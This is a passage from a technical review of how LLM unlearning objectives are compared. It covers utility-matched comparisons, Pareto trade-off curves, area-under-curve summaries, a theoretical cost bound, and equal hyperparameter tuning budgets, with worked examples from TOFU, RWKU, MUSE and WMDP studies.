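The matching was also loose on RWKU, where Llama-3-8B had to forget 50 famous people. With NPO, SAGO scored 13.3 points higher than PCGrad on questions about related people whom the model should still know, but the SAGO model also recalled more about the forgotten people (5.4 against 3.0, from 83.2 before unlearning). When recall is this low, a gap of 2.4 points can correspond to a large difference in unlearning strength, so some of SAGO's lead may come from weaker unlearning.

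Another design sets the allowed utility loss in advance. Wang and colleagues do this with their 90% and 95% limits, though they enforce them by mixing. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger instead ran unlearning at different strengths to reach a range of retain accuracies, so each of their models comes from an actual run. As strength rose, forget accuracy fell before retain accuracy had dropped much. They then retrained the unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. For knowledge from pre-training, accuracy returned close to its original level after every unlearning method, and it remained high even for models whose retain accuracy had fallen to 25%. An objective that leads on ordinary questions at equal utility loss may therefore lose that lead when the models are retrained before testing.

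### The choice of utility test

Whether two models count as matched depends on the utility test. Zhou and colleagues' two ascent runs, for example, matched on MMLU but not on other MATH problems. *UnlearningSoup* reports both retained extraction strength and TOFU's utility score, which combines questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 5% forget set. The mixed NPO model is a weighted average of several NPO runs.

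| Model | Forget text, extraction strength | Forget text, ROUGE-L | TOFU utility | Retained text, extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.497 | 0.34 |
| NPO, mixed | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.533 | 0.69 |
| Weighted ascent | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.85 |

The mixed NPO model and weighted ascent have the same TOFU utility score. NPO looks better in that comparison because its answers share far fewer words with the forgotten ones. But the NPO model has lost considerably more utility when measured by retained extraction strength. Matching the two on that measure would mean weakening NPO until it scored 0.85, which would bring back some of the forgotten text and could reverse the ranking. Gradient difference and unmixed NPO are close on both measures, so the choice of measure makes little difference when comparing them.

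Tests of text quality can also reverse a ranking. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best mixture for gradient difference beat the best mixture for NPO on the combined score, 7.78 to 7.29. But when a language model rated the fluency, relevance and correctness of answers to forget-set questions, gradient difference scored 2.2 and NPO scored 5.3, compared with 6.3 for the original model.

Extraction strength on the other invented authors is a narrow and strict test of utility, because the model must reproduce whole sentences from the knowledge that unlearning tends to damage most. MMLU is broader and more lenient, since its questions have little to do with the forgotten material. Xiao and colleagues' results fit this contrast. SAGO led PCGrad by 0.4 to 1.2 points on MMLU and by 3.4 to 13.3 points on questions about related people, although the two tests involved different models and forget sets.

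A comparison matched on MMLU will therefore favour an objective that mainly harms neighbouring knowledge, and one matched on neighbouring facts will favour an objective that mainly harms general ability. An experimenter could set a limit for each test and weaken every run until it meets all of them. The limit hardest for each objective to meet would then determine its strength, and two objectives constrained by different limits would still not have lost the same utility.

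## Reading trade-off curves instead of single runs

Comparing objectives at a single level of utility loss shows which performs best at that level, but another may perform best at a different level. A trade-off curve covers many levels by plotting forgetting against utility loss for a series of runs of one objective, from runs too weak to change much to runs that ruin the model.

### Building a curve

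To make a curve, an experimenter picks a setting that controls strength, such as the learning rate or the retain weight, and runs the objective at several values of it. Run $i$ ends with a utility loss $u_i$ and a loss $b_i$ on the probes. If one run loses 12 points of utility and 38 points on the probes, while another loses 10 and 40, nobody has a reason to use the former. Dropping all such runs leaves the Pareto front. Its height at a utility loss $u$ is the most forgetting that any run achieved without losing more utility than $u$:

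$$b(u)=\max\{b_i : u_i\le u\}.$$

This formula draws a staircase. Many plots join the points with straight lines instead, which suggests intermediate models that nobody has trained.

In the following invented example, objective A forgets quickly and then levels off, while B starts slowly and goes further.

| Utility loss (invented) | Probe forgetting, A | Probe forgetting, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
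| 5 | 36 | 25 |
| 10 | 40 | 42 |
| 20 | 42 | 60 |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the curves cross at a utility loss of about 9. A is the better choice for someone who accepts a loss of 5, where it leads by 11 points, and B is the better choice at a loss of 20, where it leads by 18. A comparison of A at a loss of 5 with B at a loss of 20 would show B ahead by 24 points, but it wouldn't show that A is better for users who accept only a small loss.

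### One curve or two

Suppose a paper reports that one objective forgets more broadly than another. If the runs of both objectives fall on a single curve, the gap came from strength, because the weaker run could have reached the same point at a higher strength. If one curve lies below the other at every utility loss, changing the strength cannot close the gap, so the objective itself matters, provided that the other settings were equally well tuned for both. If the curves cover different ranges of utility loss, they can be compared only where those ranges overlap.

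Noise complicates this diagnosis. The random seed fixes the order of the training examples and, in RMU, the direction of the target vector, so runs that differ only in seed end at points that differ on both axes. The choice of test questions adds error too. With 100 facts, a recovery rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. If a test recovers none of the 100, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

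A useful uncertainty band needs several seeds for every setting on each trade-off curve. The experimenter can resample the seeds and facts many times and redraw the curves each time, keeping all rewordings of a fact together because they tend to succeed or fail together. Both objectives are tested on the same questions, so the band should describe the difference between the two curves. A narrow band around zero is evidence that the objectives share one curve, but if the band is wide and includes zero, the experiment was too small to tell.

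A front built from more runs also looks better by chance, because it keeps only the best-scoring runs. If the true amount of forgetting is 30 points in every run and noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 runs scores about 33.5 on average and the best of 20 about 35.6. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage.

### How a single score picks a point

Many papers combine the two axes into one number by giving each a weight. In the invented example, subtracting utility loss from forgetting weights them equally. A's best run is then at a loss of 5 (36 − 5 = 31), B's is at 20 (60 − 20 = 40), and B wins. If utility loss counts three times as much, A's best run stays the same (36 − 15 = 21), B's moves to a loss of 10 (42 − 30 = 12), and A wins. Both the point that represents each curve and the ranking of the objectives therefore depend on the weights.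 A run where the front curves inward cannot win under any weights, although it may be the best choice for a particular limit on utility loss.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, use an equal-weight score to choose hyperparameters and to rank their results. They test whether textbook chapters written by a language model can replace a forget set assembled by experts. Their score is

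$$U=-0.5\,S_f+0.5\,S_r.$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the target domain. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: GSM8K, MMLU and TriviaQA. The target questions are multiple-choice and the forget sets are running text, so the forgetting axis measures performance on a format not seen during unlearning.

The table compares two forget sets for removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B. Both runs use representation rerouting (RR), which, like RMU, works on a model's activations. The generated set contains the textbook chapters, and the filtered set contains relevant passages that GPT-4o-mini selected from public text collections. The last column applies different weights to the published results.

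| Forget set | Accuracy on target questions | $S_f$ | $S_r$ | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.0% | | | | |
| Generated | 37.7% | −46.9 | −4.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Filtered | 26.8% | −62.3 | −16.6 | 22.9 | 15.0 |

The filtered set ranks above the generated set when the weights are equal, but below it when general ability gets slightly more weight. The filtered set cut accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions from 74.3% to 29.4%, while the generated set left it at 73.4%, so few people who wanted a usable model would agree with the equal-weight ranking.

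Because the score uses percentage changes, the same weights also have different effects in different domains. If accuracy falls to the guessing level of 25%, the drop adds 32 points to the score when it starts from Llama's 71.0% in biosecurity, but only 20 when it starts from Mistral-7B's 41.5% in cybersecurity. The same loss of general ability therefore cancels a larger share of the points for complete forgetting in cybersecurity.

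Zhu and colleagues report the average of the three highest-scoring runs from each search. Each search includes four random seeds for sampling the forget set, so the top three may rank highly partly because of lucky samples. Their average also doesn't show how much a typical result varies. The listed settings give 72 runs for RMU and 24 for RR, so RMU has more chances at a high score. For two of the searches, they also plot every run and mark the Pareto front, so a reader who weighs the trade-off differently can pick another point.

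### The same sweep against two measures of utility

Singh and colleagues traced curves for four objectives by fixing the weight of the forget loss and varying the weight of the retain loss. They used the same model, forget questions and 60 training passes as in their learning-rate search. The forgetting axis shows the share of facts that at least one unseen rewording could recover, so these curves measure breadth. For the win rate, another language model compared the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, and 0.50 means the answers were equally good. The table gives 12 of the 22 runs.

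| Objective | Retain weight | Recoverable facts | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 76% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 0% | 58.4% | 0.21 |
| | 0.8 | 8% | 59.6% | 0.31 |
| | 0.95 | 16% | 60.3% | 0.29 |
| | 0.98 | 67% | 60.1% | 0.18 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| | 2 | 2% | 59.5% | 0.50 |
| | 3 | 38% | 59.8% | 0.52 |
| | 5 | 48% | 59.8% | 0.52 |
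| RMU | 0.5 | 19% | 56.6% | 0.38 |
| | 1.2 | 25% | 56.1% | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.5 | 25% | 58.1% | 0.07 |
| | 1.1 | 33% | 58.1% | 0.10 |

When the win rate measures utility, JensUn's curve lies outside the other three throughout. JensUn reaches a win rate of 0.50 with 2% of the facts recoverable, while gradient difference never exceeds 0.31 and RMU never exceeds 0.44. The win rates come from 100 requests, so each has a standard error of up to 0.05. Sampling error could account for JensUn's lead over RMU in win rate, but RMU also left at least 18% of the facts recoverable. No run in the separate learning-rate search closes the gap. Unlearning strength is therefore a poor explanation of JensUn's lead on this measure.

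With MMLU as the utility measure, the curves for JensUn and gradient difference cross. JensUn leads when at most 2% of the facts may be recoverable, and gradient difference leads when the limit is 8% or more. Its lead is at most 0.8 points, about one standard error for the 5,000 MMLU questions used. Singh and colleagues also advise against relying on MMLU here, because it only checks which option the model rates highest and so can miss a loss of fluency. This matters for gradient difference, because much of its low win rate comes from answers that repeat single tokens.

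Their statement that JensUn consistently lies on the Pareto front is a little too strong, because on MMLU, gradient difference with a weight of 0.95 beats JensUn's two weakest runs on both axes.

The sweep also shows why a curve needs repeated seeds and more than one adjustable setting. SimNPO's accuracy on the retain questions used in training is 76.3% at a weight of 0.9, 70.2% at 1.0 and 78.4% at 1.1. If the weight had a smooth effect, accuracy would not dip at 1.0, so random variation probably moves individual runs by several points. RMU's recoverable share stays between 18% and 25% at every retain weight, while a higher learning rate brought it lower, so varying the retain weight alone traces only a short piece of RMU's curve. For gradient difference, the share jumps from 16% to 67% between weights of 0.95 and 0.98, and the sweep has no runs between those weights.

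### What the forgetting axis measures

Pareto fronts can come from very large searches and still not measure how far unlearning generalizes. *Forget What Comes Next* compares six existing methods with a new one, PINT, using fronts drawn from about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. PINT trains the model so that its final-layer activations on forget text carry as little information as possible about the next token. It measures the dependence between the activations and the next token with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero when two quantities are independent. A retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values, and a weight on the forget term sets the unlearning strength.

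The forgetting axis differs between benchmarks. On TOFU, it shows how many words of the recorded answers the model still produces when asked the questions used in unlearning, so the TOFU fronts measure only direct forgetting. On WMDP, the models unlearn from research papers or code-related text and then answer multiple-choice questions, so the axis shows forgetting in an unseen format.

In MUSE News, a benchmark built from 889 BBC articles, the same runs have scores on both kinds of test. One test gives the model the start of a passage it was meant to forget and compares its continuation with the original. The other asks questions about the articles, which the model saw only as running text. The target is the score of a model trained without the articles. On the passages, PINT reached the target with 91% of the model's original utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%. On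 the questions, no method reached the target with more than two-thirds intact. A trade-off curve based on the passages alone would therefore have greatly understated how much utility the model loses when it forgets more broadly.

PINT's largest lead is also on a test of exact examples. Researchers added random noise to some sequences while training a model, and a statistical test detects whether the trained model still carries a trace of that noise. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods. Noise can't be reworded or reformatted as a fact can, so the result cannot show whether PINT makes a model forget facts more broadly.

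Better evidence on breadth comes from a smaller experiment with invented people. A model first learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 people, then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep their majors. The test used phrasings absent from training. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and to 97% with PINT, averaged over three seeds. The gap remained after the researchers tuned RMU over layers and other settings. RMU may have failed to separate the occupations from the majors because it pulls all forget texts towards one activation vector, and here the forgotten and retained facts concern the same people.

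All runs within a benchmark share a single seed, so the fronts have no seed-based uncertainty bands. Every method received nine runs in the noise benchmark, but search sizes differ elsewhere because the researchers extended each range until it covered the whole trade-off and added values where results changed sharply. Gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, PINT has two settings, and SimNPO has at least four on most benchmarks, so PINT's lead probably does not come from having more settings to search. Small gaps between fronts could still come from chance or the choice of ranges.

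### What the area under a curve adds up

The area under a curve summarises it without choosing a single point. *Forget What Comes Next* rescales forgetting so that $f=0$ is the original model and $f=1$ is the target. With $U(f)$ for the best utility among runs that forget at least $f$, as a share of the original utility, the area is

$$A=\int_0^1 U(f)\,df.$$

A method that reaches the target without losing utility scores 1. PINT averages 0.95, and the best of the other methods averages 0.90. On six of the eight benchmarks, PINT has the largest area or comes within 1% of it. The calculation caps utility at its original level, which some runs on TOFU exceed because their retain loss trains the model on answers that the utility test also uses.

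The area under a trade-off curve gives equal weight to every level of forgetting, including levels too low to be useful. A difference of 0.05 in area could come from a small lead everywhere or from a large lead at levels of no practical importance. The choice of range can also change which curve scores higher. In the invented example, if both curves start at zero forgetting, their average height between utility losses of 0 and 20 is 35.8 for A and 37.0 for B. Between 0 and 10, it is 30.7 for A and 23.0 for B.

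*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compares models that learned the same facts from different texts, using areas computed from trade-off curves. Each curve plots the score on retained facts against the score on facts to be forgotten. The researchers draw separate curves for the exact training text and for rewordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Only the curves for rewordings measure how far unlearning generalizes. The researchers trace each curve by varying the number of gradient ascent steps or the size of the task vector they subtract from the model. A task vector is the change in weights produced by overfitting the model to the forget set.

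They report two areas. Norm-AUC divides both scores by their starting values, so 0.5 means that forgotten and retained knowledge decline at the same rate. The plain AUC keeps the original scores and joins the start of each curve to the point (1, 1) by a straight line. If both scores start at $s$ and $N$ is the Norm-AUC, the curve contributes an area of $s^2N$ and the straight line contributes $(1-s^2)/2$, which gives

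$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12+s^2\left(N-\tfrac12\right).$$

When $N$ is above 0.5, a model that scored higher on the facts before unlearning gets a larger AUC even if its unlearning is no more selective. Models trained on several paraphrases of each fact started with higher scores on rewordings. For Llama-2-7B on the relational facts in the Eval-DU+ dataset, the starting scores were 0.68 with paraphrases and 0.47 without.

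By the paper's count, training on paraphrases gave an equal or larger area under the curve in 44 of 48 comparisons on unseen rewordings and in 39 of 48 on the training text. The exceptions on rewordings are all in Norm-AUC. In one of them, a task vector on Llama-3-8B, the model trained without paraphrases has a higher Norm-AUC (0.63 against 0.59) but a lower AUC (0.54 against 0.56). On the paper's extension of TOFU, the starting scores are 0.12 and 0.16, so even perfectly selective unlearning could not raise the AUC above 0.507 and 0.513. The reported values of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore hardly distinguish good unlearning from bad.

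Norm-AUC is therefore better for comparing how selectively two methods unlearn. On unseen rewordings, the task vector had a larger Norm-AUC than gradient ascent in 16 of 24 pairings, a smaller one in 5, and the same in 3. The largest gap was 0.11, in favour of gradient ascent.

How the training text was organised mattered about as much. When models had learned from paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, gradient ascent scored between 0.45 and 0.54 on Eval-DU+, so it removed both kinds of knowledge at similar rates. The two methods scored 0.02 to 0.13 higher when the models were asked to forget everything about certain people, so that whole paragraphs belonged to the forget set. They scored 0.09 to 0.14 higher when the forget set was unchanged but each fact was written as a separate sentence within the paragraph.

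### A lower bound on the cost of forgetting

No objective's curve could reach full forgetting at zero utility loss if forgetting always had a cost. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* proves a lower bound on this cost for knowledge from pre-training. Let $s_T$ be a model's score on the target concepts and $s_H$ its score on other concepts that it should keep. Forgetting succeeds once $s_T$ falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below, so the required drop is $\gamma=s_T(\theta_0)-\tau$. For the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, the bound is

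$$s_H(\theta_0)-s_H(\theta_u)\ \ge\ \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\ >\ 0.$$

Knowledge added by fine-tuning can be removed with no loss of useful performance by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning, but only if nothing else from the fine-tuning is worth keeping. On TOFU, restoring those weights would also remove what the model learned about the authors it is meant to retain.

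Let $d=\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|$ be the distance that unlearning moves the weights. Three assumptions are enough to derive a bound of this form. First, the target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Second, the score on other concepts satisfies $s_H(\theta_u)\le s_H(\theta_0)+\varepsilon_0d-\frac{\mu}{2}d^2$, so a move can bring a small gain at first, but the quadratic penalty eventually outweighs it. Third, the required drop $\gamma$ in the target score exceeds $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$.

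Lowering the target score by $\gamma$ requires a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. At a distance $d$, the other concepts lose at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2-\varepsilon_0d$, which grows with $d$ once $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0/\mu$. Since $\gamma/K$ is more than twice $\varepsilon_0/\mu$, the smallest possible loss occurs at $d=\gamma/K$, and substituting this value proves the bound. For example, with $K=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, the other concepts lose at least 0.01 when the target score drops by 0.4 and at least 0.06 when it drops by 0.8.

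The quadratic penalty is a strong assumption because it must apply in every direction in which unlearning might move the weights. Many combined changes to a language model's billions of weights may leave the other concepts unaffected. If even one such change removes the target knowledge, $\mu$ cannot be positive and the bound no longer applies. For example, Zhou and colleagues' restricted ascent reduced forget-set accuracy without reducing accuracy on GSM8K. The penalty also cannot hold at large distances, since a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1.

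Training on retain examples weakens the assumption further, because it can raise $s_H$ well above its starting value. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reports that some methods raised scores on unseen questions about retained concepts while lowering scores on the forget set. Even where the bound holds, its constants depend only on the model and the two scores, so it is the same for every objective and cannot explain why one objective's curve lies above another's.

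## Giving every objective the same tuning budget

One trade-off curve can lie below another because its objective is worse or because nobody found good hyperparameter settings for it. Matching the utility loss does not rule out poor settings. Researchers therefore usually give every objective the same tuning budget, which is either the number of settings tried or the compute used to try them. They then report the setting that scores best on a chosen selection metric. Both the budget and the selection metric can change which objective ranks first.

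### Why the best of many trials beats the best of few

Suppose an objective has four settings, which score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A researcher who tries one at random gets 0.45 on average. A researcher who tries three and reports the best usually gets a higher score, although the objective is the same.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the expected gain. Sort the scores of the $N$ settings as $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_N$, and draw $n$ settings at random, allowing repeats. All $n$ draws score $v_i$ or less with probability $(i/N)^n$, so the expected best score is

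$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

For three draws from the four settings, this gives

$$\frac{0.2\times1+0.3\times7+0.5\times19+0.8\times37}{64}\approx0.65.$$

The next table compares this objective with a steadier one, whose four settings score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Trials | Expected best, uneven objective | Expected best, steady objective |
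|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The steady objective wins with one trial, ties with two and loses with three. An equal budget can therefore favour either objective, depending on the size of the budget. Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best score at every budget, so readers can see where a ranking changes. The formula slightly understates the result of a grid search, which never tries the same setting twice. Trying three different settings out of these four would give an expected best score of 0.725.

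Tuning the baselines again has closed reported gaps between methods in several other fields. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found that most variants of the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that loss functions that teach a network to place similar items close together were only marginally better than much older ones. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did about as well as methods designed for unfamiliar kinds of data.

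### Equal trials do not give equal coverage

With 27 trials, a researcher can test 27 learning rates for plain gradient ascent, but a full grid for an objective with three hyperparameters covers only three values of each.

Random search has a similar problem when several controls have to be right at once. Suppose an objective works well only if each control falls in the best tenth of its range. Then 27 random trials have a 94% chance of including a good setting if the objective has one control, but less than a 3% chance if it has three. The disadvantage disappears if only one of the three controls matters, because random trials still give that control 27 different values.

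The number of controls can also be misleading, because two controls can act almost as one. *Learning What to Forget* searches over both a forget weight and a retain weight for every objective, but AdamW largely cancels any factor common to both, so the search is mostly over their ratio.

Most researchers measure the tuning budget in trials. *UnlearningSoup* allowed seven tuned runs per objective, and *Forget What Comes Next* allowed nine per method in its noise benchmark. But trials can differ greatly in how much compute they use. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran SimNPO for 200 epochs and MemFlex, which first selects which parts of the network to change, for 20. A budget measured in epochs would allow ten MemFlex trials for each SimNPO trial. Measuring the budget in compute is fairer to objectives that need little of it, and it suits a developer whose main limit is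 processor time.

The attention researchers give each method is harder to measure. Boglioni and colleagues report that SimNPO was relatively straightforward to tune, whereas AlphaEdit, which edits selected weight matrices directly, needed extensive tuning of its edit size, target layers, regularization and other settings. Researchers also know their own method best, and may have tried dozens of settings while developing it, before they began counting trials for the comparison.

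In *Learning What to Forget*, the new method, ATWU, may have received some tuning beyond its official budget. ATWU learns which words of a forget answer carry the fact and concentrates the forgetting on them. Its chosen settings on TOFU include a retain weight of 0.50, a forget weight of 3.00, an exponent of 7.00 and learning rates of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.50 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the other methods have values such as 1.28 and 2.82, which are typical of an automatic search over a continuous range. ATWU's round numbers suggest that a person chose its settings, or at least the starting point of the search.

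### Eight methods with 27 trials each

Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods the same tuning budget and compared them on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. Among them, IdkDPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the recorded answer, and AltPO trains it to prefer an invented but plausible answer. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own original predictions after lowering the score of each token in the recorded answer.

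The stated budget was 27 trials per method, but the published grids contain 27 settings for only five of the methods, with 24 for SimNPO and 20 each for gradient difference and training on "I don't know" answers. The shortfall probably matters little, because if trial scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 is on average only about 0.13 standard deviations above the best of 20.

Dorna and colleagues measured three things, each on a scale where higher is better:

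- Forgetting combines extraction strength, the share of answer tokens predicted correctly, the probability of reworded text, and TOFU's comparison of a reworded true answer with false ones.
- Utility combines TOFU's utility score with the fluency of answers to questions related to the forget set.
- Privacy uses membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when the results resemble those for a model retrained without the forget set.

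They selected each method's setting by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, an average that stays low if either score is low. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. For the final ranking, they used the harmonic mean of forgetting, utility and privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | All three | Forgetting and utility only |
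|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

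Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't, although both rankings use the same models. SimNPO scores only 0.01 higher than RMU with privacy included and 0.04 lower without it.

The reversal comes from over-forgetting. The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet it scores only 0.31 on forgetting because it can still predict parts of the answers, which contain common phrases and often repeat words from the question. Gradient difference reaches 0.97 by making the answers far less probable than the retrained model does. The forgotten texts then stand out as abnormally unlikely, and gradient difference's privacy score drops sharply. But the forgetting score alone does not determine privacy, since RMU and NPO have similar forgetting scores and very different privacy scores.

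Selecting on forgetting and utility therefore favors runs that unlearn too strongly. The published table lists the retrained model at 0.58 in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores (0.31 and 0.99) is 0.47. With a score of 0.47, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight methods that are supposed to imitate it.

SimNPO may have placed first partly because its grid did not reach high enough strengths. Its selected run scored 0.49 on the selection metric, so none of its other trials scored higher. If its grid had contained a stronger run with the same forgetting score (0.52) and utility score (0.99) as NPO's selected run, the selection rule would have chosen it. If that run's privacy score had also matched NPO's 0.06, SimNPO's final score would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.15. NPO's grid, in turn, may have contained a weaker run with much better privacy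 that the selection rule did not choose.

The final order is therefore poor evidence about the objectives themselves. Dorna and colleagues caution that different ranking schemes produce very different orders. They have released all the unlearned models from their study so others can test different ways of selecting and ranking them.

### How the selection metric sets the strength

Selecting hyperparameters by recall on the exact forget questions leaves the unlearning strength arbitrary once that recall reaches zero. Suppose three runs of one objective all have zero recall on those questions, while reworded questions recover 45%, 20% and 5% of the facts. The runs tie on the selection metric, so the reported breadth of forgetting depends on how the researcher breaks the tie. If the metric also rewards retention, the run with the weakest unlearning, and so the narrowest forgetting, will usually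 score best.

Near-ties in the selection metric occur in practice. For the RWKU benchmark, *Learning What to Forget* selects runs by their word overlap with the reference answers on questions about related facts, minus the same overlap on questions about the forgotten people. ATWU's three best learning rates scored 0.512, 0.511 and 0.510. Their overlap on the forgotten people, which measures remaining recall, was 0.050, 0.072 and 0.100. The third run therefore scored only 0.002 below the first but had twice the remaining recall.

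On TOFU, *Learning What to Forget* selects hyperparameters by extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, both in the original wording. The final test uses reworded questions, as Singh and colleagues did, to measure how far unlearning generalizes. A language model judges the answers, and the worst result for each question counts. Forget quality is the percentage by which unlearning lowers this score. Retain degradation is the percentage loss on reworded retain questions. The net score is forget quality minus retain degradation, with a minimum of zero.

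The table shows how poorly the selection metric can predict this result for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 1% forget set. DPO here trains the model to prefer refusals, and SatImp is a form of weighted ascent that also estimates each token's importance.

| Method | Selection metric | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ascent | 0.582 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| ATWU | 0.558 | 41.7 | 12.1 | 29.5 |
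| SatImp | 0.536 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 31.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.487 | 41.7 | 7.9 | 33.7 |
| NPO | 0.454 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 40.7 |
| DPO | 0.432 | 80.6 | 8.3 | 72.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.405 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| JensUn | 0.304 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 3.5 |

Among the first six methods, those with a higher selection metric always have a lower net score. The forget set has only 40 questions, so some of this order may be due to chance. Part of DPO's lead may also come from how the two tests work. Extraction strength is measured by giving the model the beginning of the recorded answer, which can bypass a learned refusal, whereas the judge sees only the refusal. The settings came from a search on the 10% forget set, and a run on the 1% set makes about a tenth as many updates, so many of these runs were probably too weak.

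The mismatch also appears on the 10% set, where the search took place. ATWU and FUNDIAL, which concentrates the forgetting on nouns, have almost the same selection metric (0.717 and 0.712), but their net scores are 78.1 and 35.4. The gap may come from the methods, but another FUNDIAL setting with a slightly lower selection metric might have forgotten much more broadly. The judge scored only the selected settings, so the published results don't show which explanation is right.

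A selection metric also has to detect whether the knowledge is present at all. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 30 models trained with the forget-set facts and 30 trained without them. They calculated how often each metric gave a higher score to a model from the first group than to one from the second. Guessing would give 0.5. The truth ratio, TOFU's comparison of true and false answers, reached 0.95 and extraction strength 0.92. The probability of reworded text had the lowest result, 0.71, although it was one of the two measures in their selection score that used rewordings. They kept it because it ranked among the four best measures of knowledge after they added two tests of robustness. It scored highest of the 12 in the test that briefly retrained the models on the forget set (0.98), but was among the lower-scoring metrics in the test that stored the weights at reduced precision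 (0.60).

### Separate probes for tuning and testing

Researchers could avoid the weaknesses of exact recall by selecting settings on the probes themselves, but the reported breadth would then be too high, because each setting would be chosen partly for happening to suit those questions. An objective with more trials would have more chances to benefit, and its performance on new wordings would remain unmeasured.

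Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set. In ordinary machine learning, researchers keep test data out of tuning because the model has to work on examples it has never seen. In unlearning, the developer knows which examples to remove and can keep adjusting the model until they are gone. This defense doesn't cover scores that require a retrained model, since no developer would have those scores during tuning.

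The argument is sound for direct forgetting, because a developer who must remove 400 answers can check all 400 before release. It doesn't extend to breadth, because the developer cannot list every question a user might ask. A breadth score estimates how the model would do on those unlisted questions, and tuning on the questions used for the estimate makes the estimate unreliable. Dorna and colleagues leave open whether selection metrics must differ from the final metrics. They make the same criticism of Wang and colleagues' use of extraction strength, and acknowledge that their own comparison has the problem to a lesser degree.

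The solution is to split the probes before tuning begins, using some to help choose the setting and holding out the rest for the reported result. For the Challenger facts, the tuning probes might be paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the held-out probes might be indirect and reversed questions. Splitting only the paraphrases would be a weaker check, because two paraphrases of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

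The selection rule also needs to limit unlearning strength. One option is to consider only runs in which the model loses no more than 5% of its utility, and choose the one with the lowest recall on the tuning probes. This favors broad forgetting but excludes runs that achieve it by ruining the model. The utility tests should also be split into tuning and held-out sets, because the search may find a setting that protects only the abilities tested during tuning.

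A stricter design also uses different facts for tuning and testing. Boglioni and colleagues tune on one set of invented people and test on another, so the final result shows whether the settings work for a new deletion request. This design suits a company that handles many requests and cannot run a new hyperparameter search for each. A developer with a single important request would learn more from tuning on that request and holding out some of the probes for testing.

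### What recent papers do

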